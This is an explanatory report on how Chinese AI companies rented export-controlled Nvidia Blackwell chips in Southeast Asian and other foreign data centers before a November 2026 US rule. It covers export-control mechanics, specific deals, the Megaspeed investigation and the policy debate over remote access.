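# How Chinese AI companies rented export-controlled Nvidia chips abroad before November 2026

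## What US chip export controls covered and what they left out

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The restrictions mainly affected data-center processors from Nvidia, the American company that supplies most AI developers, and Washington revised them several times over the next four years. But until November 2026 they did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries and using them over the internet. By 2026 Chinese companies were renting tens of thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, which Nvidia has shipped in volume since 2025 and may not sell to China. Many of these chips were in Southeast Asia.

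Officials, members of Congress and the chip industry disagreed about whether to allow Chinese companies to rent these chips abroad, and whether all of the rentals were legal is still disputed. Understanding either dispute requires knowing what the chips do, how an export license works, and which chips China could buy when.

### What an AI chip does, and what it means to rent one

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To produce an answer, a computer combines the user's input with those numbers by multiplying and adding billions of times. An AI chip is a processor that can do a great many of these multiplications at once.

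Developers use such chips for two jobs, training and inference. In training, the developer feeds the model text, images or other data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce it. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips with fast links between them. Inference is running the trained model for its users, with those numbers fixed. A single answer takes almost no processing compared with a training run, but a popular service answers millions of people all day, so inference also takes a lot of hardware. It depends more than training does on how fast a chip can read its own memory, and less on arithmetic speed and the links between chips. *Compute* is the usual word for the processing capacity that both jobs use.

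A developer does not need to own the chips it uses. A data center operator can buy and install them and pay for power and cooling. The customer then logs in over a network, loads software and data, and pays by the hour or under a long contract. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and export lawyers call the customer's side of it remote access. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, still require a chip to be physically present, but judges rented compute more than sufficient for training the most advanced models. Much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years.

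### How the export rules work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine which goods, software and technology need a US government license before they leave the country or change hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

To find out whether an export needs a license, a seller first checks whether the item is on BIS's list of controlled products. Since 2022, the list has had one entry for advanced AI chips and another for the computers that contain them. The seller then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most relevant here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The seller also has to consider who will receive the item and for what purpose, because certain buyers and uses require a license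 even in countries where the item otherwise wouldn't need one. If no license is required, the seller can ship. Otherwise, the seller applies to BIS, which announces in advance whether it will presume approval, decide case by case, or presume denial for each kind of application. A presumption of denial is close to a ban.

These rules also apply outside the United States. They cover chips made in foreign factories if production relied on certain American technology, software or equipment, as well as later resale from one foreign country to another. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and sold through a distributor in Singapore remains subject to them throughout.

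A chip can be subject to the rules without needing a license. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand were in none of the country groups for which BIS enforced a license requirement on AI chips, and BIS did not add them by name until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Before then, a Malaysian-owned data center could generally buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license.

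### How to measure a chip

To decide which chips are too fast to sell freely, BIS needs a number. The one it has used since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count one multiplication plus one addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length puts different chips on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest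 category regardless of its other features. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP a little below 16,000.

Researchers who want to add up a mixed stock of chips use a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies. It defined a chip's H100e value as its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of the H100. By this measure, 1,000 B200s, which are Blackwell chips, equal about 2,500 H100s, while 1,000 H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed for China, equal about 150.

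The unit doesn't account for memory, which matters for China because Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory for its modest computing power. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference, even though it counts as only 0.15 units.

### What Nvidia could sell to China

The table lists the stages. The purchase figures are ChinaTalk's estimates, based largely on company filings and data from the research group Epoch AI.

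| Period | What needed a license for China | Nvidia chips a Chinese buyer could get | Estimated purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until October 2022 | No AI chips as such | A100 | 198,000 A100s (62,000 H100e) |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Chips above set limits on arithmetic speed and on the link to other chips | A800, H800 | 121,000 A800s (38,000 H100e) and 116,000 H800s (116,000 H100e) |
| November 2023 to April 2025 | Chips above set levels of TPP and performance density | H20 | 1.5 million H20s (224,000 H100e) |
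| April 2025 to January 2026 | The H20 as well | H20, with a license | No separate figure |
| From January 15, 2026 | The same chips, with easier review up to the level of the H200 | H20 and H200, with a license; no Blackwell | H200 orders still pending in April 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It cited military reasons, including nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and signals intelligence, as well as the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also set a presumption of denial for most license applications. One technical test limited the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips to 600 gigabytes a second, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022).

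Nvidia easily got around that test by slowing the links on its A100 and H100 while leaving their computing speed roughly unchanged. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk describes both as barely downgraded and blames poor design of the controls. Quartz reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s to train the models that alarmed Silicon Valley in early 2025.

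In October 2023, BIS replaced its test of chip-to-chip data transfer speed with one based on total processing performance (TPP), effective November 17. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits. Without it, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from more small chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses, and Nvidia released the H20.

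Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a license until April 2025, when Washington told the company that this chip would need one too. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that deliveries would resume after an agreement with the Trump administration, according to Caixin Global (2025). To push Chinese companies toward domestic chips, Beijing soon barred them from buying the H20, according to reports collected in Channels Television's *The US-China Chip War in Dates* (2025).

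In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the administration formally rescinded it in November 2026.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, to approved customers in China. The offer excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 and H200 are under the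 TPP limit, but the B200, which is about two and a half times as fast, is well over it.

These sales were subject to other conditions. An exporter has to certify that its shipments of a chip to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export. The exporter must also list any remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are there. On February 24, 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

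Companies in China could not buy Blackwell chips through ordinary channels at any stage. From late 2023 until early 2026, the best Nvidia chip offered to them, the H20, had about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of an H100, and renting became attractive during this period. Other makers sold faster chips than the H20. By ChinaTalk's figures, the MI308X, from the American company AMD, had about two-thirds of an H100's speed but sold in far smaller numbers than the H20, and the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, had about three-quarters of an H100's speed on paper.

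### Renting, owning abroad and smuggling

The license requirement applied to the chip itself and depended on the country it was going to and the company that would take delivery. Someone in Shanghai could use a chip in a Malaysian data center over the internet without any chip entering China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the problem in much the same way when it issued the November rule. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS spoke of bringing protections on remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment.

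BIS treated Chinese companies that owned chips abroad quite differently from those that rented them, though people often confuse the two. The 2022 controls applied to chips going to China or changing hands within it, so a Chinese company could order chips through a subsidiary elsewhere. By October 2023, BIS was citing credible public reports that Chinese companies were doing this and using the chips in data centers they operated outside China. It responded with what this report calls the headquarters rule. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips are destined for a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

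BIS kept the presumption of denial for these foreign deliveries even when it relaxed its policy on the H200. As a result, since January 2026 a Chinese company has had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2023 that the headquarters rule was meant to keep Chinese companies from setting up cloud servers in other countries and training their AI models there. But the rule depended on where the recipient of the chips was headquartered, so it did not apply to a Malaysian, Japanese or American operator that bought chips and sold time on them to a Chinese customer. BIS recognized this gap. In the same document, it asked the public what further rules might be warranted for infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers whose customers were developing large AI models, but it imposed none.

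Smugglers move restricted chips, typically H100s, H200s or B200s, into China without the required license, which is clearly illegal. Smuggled chips are also worth less to their new owner because Nvidia does not service large smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk questions how usable many of them are for big jobs. Rented chips stay where the operator installed them, so the Chinese customer gets only their output, and the operator can cut off access.

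A sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even when the buyer is the subsidiary of a foreign parent, and Tan concludes that a Chinese company could also lawfully rent chips from a data center in the United States. Far less information is available about how often this happened than about rentals abroad. Tan suspects that Chinese companies preferred other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States.

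The regulations clearly distinguish renting chips abroad from owning them, but the distinction is less clear in practice. A customer that reserves an entire data center for seven years, perhaps one built to its order, has most of what an owner has except legal title. ChinaTalk's count of remotely accessed compute includes both ordinary cloud rentals and clusters that Chinese companies built abroad for their own use. Tan calls the rental arrangements perfectly legal under the law as of May 2026. In the November rule, BIS made its own assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster calls those assertions significant but contestable.

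## How Chinese companies rented Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia

### One deal from start to finish

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia to a data center in Jakarta, where INF Tech, a Chinese startup based in Shanghai, was renting them. INF Tech develops AI for finance and health care. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the Journal's findings.

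Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California company that builds servers. Aivres put them into servers and sold those to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Indosat had the servers installed at its own data center in Jakarta by October 2025. INF Tech signed a contract to use the servers but never owned them, and the chips stayed in Indonesia.

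Indosat went ahead with the hardware purchase only after Aivres had found it a customer, INF Tech, and INF Tech had signed. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai reportedly took part in the negotiations. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, runs the university's AI institute.

Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, for a total of 2,304 Blackwell chips. Each rack links 72 chips so closely that they can work as one machine. The price comes to about $3.1 million a rack, or $43,000 a chip. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate for the B200, the purchase is equivalent to roughly 5,800 H100s.

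The most contentious party was Aivres. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. In 2023 the US government put Inspur on the Entity List for allegedly working on Chinese military supercomputers. Suppliers need a license to sell controlled goods to the foreign organizations on that list. Aivres, Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were not on it, and export lawyers told the Journal that the deal complied with the rules. PC Gamer's article also wrongly says the servers were delivered to China, which would make the deal smuggling rather than a rental.

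INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and follows US export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team vets partners before they receive any products. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said every foreign customer faces the same regulations, whether American or Chinese.

### How the business grew

Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips well before Blackwell, and some of the first providers were American. The Information reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offered Chinese customers, including AI startups, access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Many smaller cloud companies in the United States, Europe and Asia did the same.

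Public tenders show some of the demand. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents that Chinese organizations had posted over the previous year. At least 11 of the organizations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, according to Hale's *Chinese firms are gaining access to top US technology and AI*. Four named Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, as their provider, though they went through local intermediaries. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for time on servers with A100 and H100 chips. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws.

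A university that spends $28,000 is buying a small share of someone else's machines, but by mid-2024 investors were buying machines specifically for Chinese tenants. The Journal profiled Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who raised money in Dubai and the United States to buy AI servers. According to NDTV, his company put more than 300 servers with H100 chips into a data center in Brisbane, Australia, in June 2024, and a company in Beijing was using them three weeks later. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so the total would be about 2,400 chips.

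In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data center, according to an Asia Times summary of another Journal report. They planned to take the finished models home. After the Journal's report appeared in June, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the facts, Fortune (2025) reported.

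### ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba

The largest Chinese internet companies made much bigger arrangements. The table compares those with published figures to the INF Tech deal. The Journal and the Financial Times first reported them.

| Tenant | Owner of the hardware | Place | Chips | Reported value | Status when reported | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat | Jakarta | 2,304 in GB200 racks | About $100 million for hardware | Installed by October 2025 | Wall Street Journal |
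| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Over $2.5 billion for hardware | Planned in March 2026 | Wall Street Journal |
| ByteDance | Not named | Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200s | None given | In talks | Wall Street Journal |
| Tencent | Datasection | Japan and Australia | A large part of 15,000 B200s and B300s | Over $1.2 billion in rent | Under contract in late 2025 | Financial Times |

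ByteDance, the Chinese parent of the video app TikTok, partnered with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. A group of investors that included the Singapore venture firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. For the new project, it planned to install about 500 systems with 72 chips each, or about 36,000 chips in total.

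Aolani had previously operated about $100 million worth of hardware, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), so the new systems would cost about 25 times as much. They come to about $69,000 a chip, compared with $43,000 in Jakarta, so the two totals probably cover different equipment. Aolani was buying its servers from Aivres, which also supplied Indosat. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) gave $2.5 billion as what the hardware could cost if the plan went through. The 36,000 chips were therefore a planned number in March 2026, not a count of chips ByteDance was already using.

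ByteDance planned to use the capacity for research and development outside China and for its customers around the world, who bring in about a quarter of its revenue. Nvidia did not object, and its spokesman told the Journal that the export rules permit clouds outside controlled countries "by design." Aolani said it followed all export rules and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim to them.

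Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, rented Blackwell chips through a third party from Datasection, a cloud company in Tokyo. Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwell processors, according to a Financial Times passage quoted by Wccftech. People familiar with the arrangement said the customer was Tencent. DIGITIMES lists two purchases that add up to 15,000 chips: 5,000 B200s and, for a site in Sydney, 10,000 B300s, a later and faster version of Blackwell. Many other accounts call all 15,000 chips B200s. The B200s were for Osaka, so none of the chips were in Southeast Asia.

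Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not confirm that Tencent was the customer. "I don't say yes; I don't say no," he told Barron's, according to Asianet Newsable. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that in April 2026 Datasection blamed delays to the Sydney project on late deliveries of materials and equipment, and that its sales for the year to March fell about 10% short of its revised forecast.

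The reporting on Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, is less specific. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were both training models in Southeast Asian data centers to get access to Nvidia's best chips. In September 2026 the New York Times, after reviewing thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and contracts, reported that Aivres had shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to the region from April 2024 to February 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips made up over $3 billion of that, and Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ended up using the machines, according to Asia Times. This is good evidence that Alibaba used the region heavily, but it does not show how many chips Alibaba rented or what it paid.

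### Why both sides signed long contracts

An operator must buy chips before it can earn anything from them, and the chips lose value as Nvidia releases faster ones. A tenant that commits to renting for several years takes on much of that risk and makes it easier for the operator to borrow money.

Datasection's purchase for Osaka shows how the sums work. The company agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s and had a three-year contract worth $406 million to support the purchase, according to a version of the Financial Times story on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. If the customer pays evenly, Datasection receives about $135 million a year and recovers the price of the chips in two years. The remaining $134 million has to cover electricity, the building, interest and any profit. The hourly rent per chip is

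$406 million ÷ (5,000 chips × 3 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $3.09.

At that rate, $1.2 billion would rent about 14,800 chips for three years. This fits MEXC's statement that Tencent's contracts took up most of the first 15,000 chips, although the true number would be lower if Datasection charged more for the B300s. The parties also had options to extend the contracts.

Smaller investors also funded server rentals. In January 2025 Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that the fund's manager lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. Ooi said the promoters promised returns and urged him to "move fast before the rules tighten up."

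Chinese tenants had their own reasons to commit, since they could not buy Blackwell chips and short-term rentals were a poor substitute. Customers who share a cloud may have to queue, accept a smaller allocation than they want, and work with machines they can't customize, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud*. A company that reserves a whole cluster avoids most of these problems, which are serious for a large training run.

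But long contracts left operators dependent on very few customers. Datasection's share price had nearly tripled in 2025 by the time of the Financial Times report. It was still well below its summer peak, after a short seller attacked the business and traders worried about over-investment.

### Why Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand

The main attraction of these countries was that operators there could generally buy Blackwell chips without a US license. Washington had much more leverage over countries where buyers needed its approval. In 2024 it pressed G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to keep its access to Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. Aolani could take on ByteDance as its main tenant without having to negotiate with Washington.

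Southeast Asia also benefited from a shift away from Hong Kong, which used to be the obvious place for a data center serving southern China. American technology and telecommunications companies have scaled back plans for new undersea cables to Hong Kong since Washington raised security concerns. Developers of one such project, the Pacific Light Cable Network, had to reroute connections, and hubs such as Singapore, Taiwan and the Philippines gained from the change. Doug Adams, who runs the data center business of the Japanese telecommunications group NTT, told Asia Times that most customers in the region would now choose Singapore and its neighbors over Hong Kong. He named Indonesia, Thailand and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across the strait from Singapore, as growing markets.

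Companies with Chinese roots had already built some of the data centers. GDS, a major operator in China, set up an international arm in Singapore in 2022. The arm is now called DayOne, and GDS still owns a quarter of it. DayOne runs sites in Singapore, in Johor, on the Indonesian island of Batam and around Bangkok. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese companies could either buy computing power in Southeast Asian data centers or install their own server cabinets there. The headquarters rule would have applied to the second option if the cabinets held advanced Nvidia chips.

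Of the four countries, Thailand has the least public evidence of Chinese tenants. Datasection was planning a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok in 2026, but w.media's account does not link the project to a Chinese customer. Malaysia has the most evidence and also faced the most pressure. The United States demanded in March 2025 that it monitor every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips, and in July Malaysia began requiring permits for sending such chips on to other countries. The permit rule made smuggling harder but did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside Malaysia.

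### The search for Rubin chips

When Nvidia presented Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in January 2026, it named American customers but no Chinese ones. Chinese AI companies soon began negotiating for future access to Rubin systems in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to a Journal report that Tom's Hardware summarizes. The report identified no completed contract.

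Industry sources told Huang and Lin in June 2025 that the Middle East would probably attract more Chinese developers, after Nvidia announced deals to sell hundreds of thousands of chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE.

Chinese developers who had rented Blackwell chips told the Journal that renting them was costly and awkward, but they were looking to do it again. They evidently did not expect Chinese chips to catch up soon. Money was also a constraint. The bank UBS estimated that China's largest cloud and internet companies spent about $57 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American counterparts.

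### Megaspeed

Nobody has shown that chips in the rental deals above left the data centers. But US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of both renting chips to Chinese companies and sending chips to China.

Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and set up a Malaysian subsidiary that quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which found the purchases in trade records. Most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company that Washington had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. Megaspeed placed them in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's Nvidia imports at $4.6 billion from 2022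 to 2025, which made it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS also describes a network of owners who may have ties to China.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) also confirmed a criminal investigation in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. According to their statement, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. The departments promised action over "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges.

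Whether Megaspeed diverted chips depends largely on whether the machines it bought are still where it said they were. Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place. But Bloomberg reported a year later that Nvidia had given US officials a count of Megaspeed's purchases through hardware partners that was 50,000 chips too low. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked additional warehouses, but didn't say how many chips it found there. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports these findings, which cast doubt on Nvidia's assurances but don't prove that the uncounted chips went to China.

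Bloomberg also found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That was five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. If both the records and Nvidia's account are correct, the chips either came from another seller or had left Nvidia before June. Nvidia says the ban is still in place and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components.

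Two other governments have looked into the shipments. Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Malaysia said it was investigating whether chips had left the country again.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that Commerce's export control bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia also said that the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked." In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its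 chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A reliable published count could settle much of the dispute.

The New York Times reported on October 29, 2026 that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, acknowledged to the company that they had had an affair. He resigned on November 12, and Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). China's embassy called the espionage allegations groundless, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. Megaspeed said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025 and that its business was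 lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23. Hours later, Commerce moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and officials will presume denial. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not say any diversion had taken place. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes one of the other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions,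 as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but other coverage of the listing did not confirm the connection.

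## The case for stopping the renting and the case for allowing it

The two sides mostly agree about what happened in deals like the one in Jakarta, but disagree about what the export controls were for. If Washington wanted to keep Chinese companies from building leading AI models, renting chips undermined that aim about as much as smuggling them did. If it wanted to keep the hardware itself out of China, renting did no harm, and it brought American chipmakers and server builders billions of dollars in sales.

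### A ban on buying but not on using

The first argument for stopping the renting is that if Washington will not let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to ByteDance, it should not let ByteDance use 36,000 of them in Malaysia. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS control remote access as it controls exports. He has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls, according to Tan.

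The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party makes the same argument in a 2026 report. It argues that because the controls depend on where a chip goes rather than who uses it, they can keep the chip out of China while a Chinese company trains a frontier model on it elsewhere. The committee wants BIS to require a license for cloud access to controlled AI chips and Congress to pass Lawler's bill. In principle, it would go further and treat remote use of advanced Western models, as well as chips, as "functionally equivalent to an export."

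Nvidia replies that the rules allow such clouds "by design." That is largely accurate for the regulations before November 2026, since BIS recognized the gap in 2023 and left it open. But "by design" also suggests that officials wanted these rentals, which is harder to reconcile with the headquarters rule. BIS wrote that rule to keep Chinese companies from training models abroad.

A better argument for allowing renting is that the chips stay outside China, which gives Washington leverage it doesn't have over smuggled chips. A Chinese customer who rents a chip in Jakarta can't put it in a weapon or resell it in Shenzhen. The operator can cut the customer off at any time, and Washington can press the operator to do so because the operator will want spare parts and the next generation of chips.

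The value of this control depends on how the customer uses the chips. If a company uses them for inference, losing them interrupts its service at once. But a company that trains a model on them can copy the finished model to China, and shutting off the chips after that only prevents it from training the next one there. The four engineers who took their training data to Kuala Lumpur in 2025 planned to bring their models home this way.

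### Military use and commercial rivalry

Supporters of restrictions see rented compute as a military matter because AI is increasingly central to warfare and intelligence. Tan writes that they point to the Pentagon's use of the same chips in its automated targeting projects. A customer can also analyze intelligence in the cloud without physical access to the hardware.

A rule aimed only at military customers would not satisfy people who want to stop the renting. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, argues that advances in civilian technology feed directly into military technology. On this view, INF Tech's work on finance and health care and its statement that it does no military research matter little, because what its engineers learn could be useful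 to others.

None of the rental deals in the previous section shows a Chinese tenant doing military work on the chips. The CNAS fellow's argument doesn't depend on such a case, so it is hard to disprove or limit. Almost any advance in computing might someday help an army, so anyone making this kind of argument has to say how much compute is too much.

Tan makes a counterargument about size. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune a leading model, or adjust an existing one with some extra training, but he says training a new one would take orders of magnitude more. This is a fair point about INF Tech but a much weaker one about ByteDance, whose Malaysian project was to be about 16 times as large.

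American AI developers have invested billions of dollars in their models. The commercial argument for stopping the renting is that Chinese rivals who can rent the same chips may match those models sooner, and perhaps more cheaply, and then win customers around the world.

This argument gained force in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and also using it remotely through someone in Thailand, whom the official did not name. Days later, BIS enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies reach Nvidia chips abroad.

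The accusation against Moonshot proves little by itself, but people in the Chinese industry describe a similar pattern. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Graylin concluded from them that Chinese developers still trained their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips accessed through partners abroad.

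Protecting American AI developers from competition is a different aim from the military and human rights aims that BIS gave in 2022. It also puts American companies' interests in conflict, because OpenAI may gain if ByteDance has fewer chips, but Nvidia loses a sale.

The House Select Committee on the CCP also argues that Nvidia's suppliers can't make enough fast memory or package enough chips to meet demand, so every H200 sold to China takes parts that American companies could have used. The committee was writing about direct sales, but a Blackwell chip that an operator buys for a Chinese tenant also uses scarce parts. A chip bought for a Malaysian bank does too, so scarcity alone is no reason to single out Chinese renters.

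### Who would supply Asia

Nvidia defends the renting by pointing to competition for foreign markets. In a statement on the ByteDance project, quoted in Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, the company's spokesman said that winning the business of clouds outside the controlled countries "will decide the AI race" and bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. The spokesman said export controls had already handed the Chinese market to foreign competitors, and "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next."

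The case for allowing the renting assumes that developers tend to stay with the hardware they already use. Programmers write AI software for a particular maker's chips, and moving it to another maker's takes time and money. Most use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. As long as operators in Asia install Nvidia chips and Chinese developers rent them, both keep building around American technology. If the US government makes the chips troublesome to own, operators have a reason to consider Huawei's chips instead.

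Tan warns that some operators might turn to Chinese chips to avoid the cost of checking their customers, most of which would fall on them. Countries that turned to Chinese chips might also adopt Chinese technical standards and rules on data. Southeast Asia is a valuable market. Tan cites a forecast that co-location, in which customers put their own servers in someone else's building, will grow 42% faster there than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years.

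But Huawei would first need chips to sell. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites an estimate by US officials that the company could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. By ChinaTalk's conversion rates, matching the speed of ByteDance's 36,000 planned B200s would take about 120,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips:

36,000 × 2.5 ÷ 0.75 = 120,000

One Malaysian project would therefore have needed more than half of Huawei's estimated output for the year, while Chinese companies wanted those chips at home.

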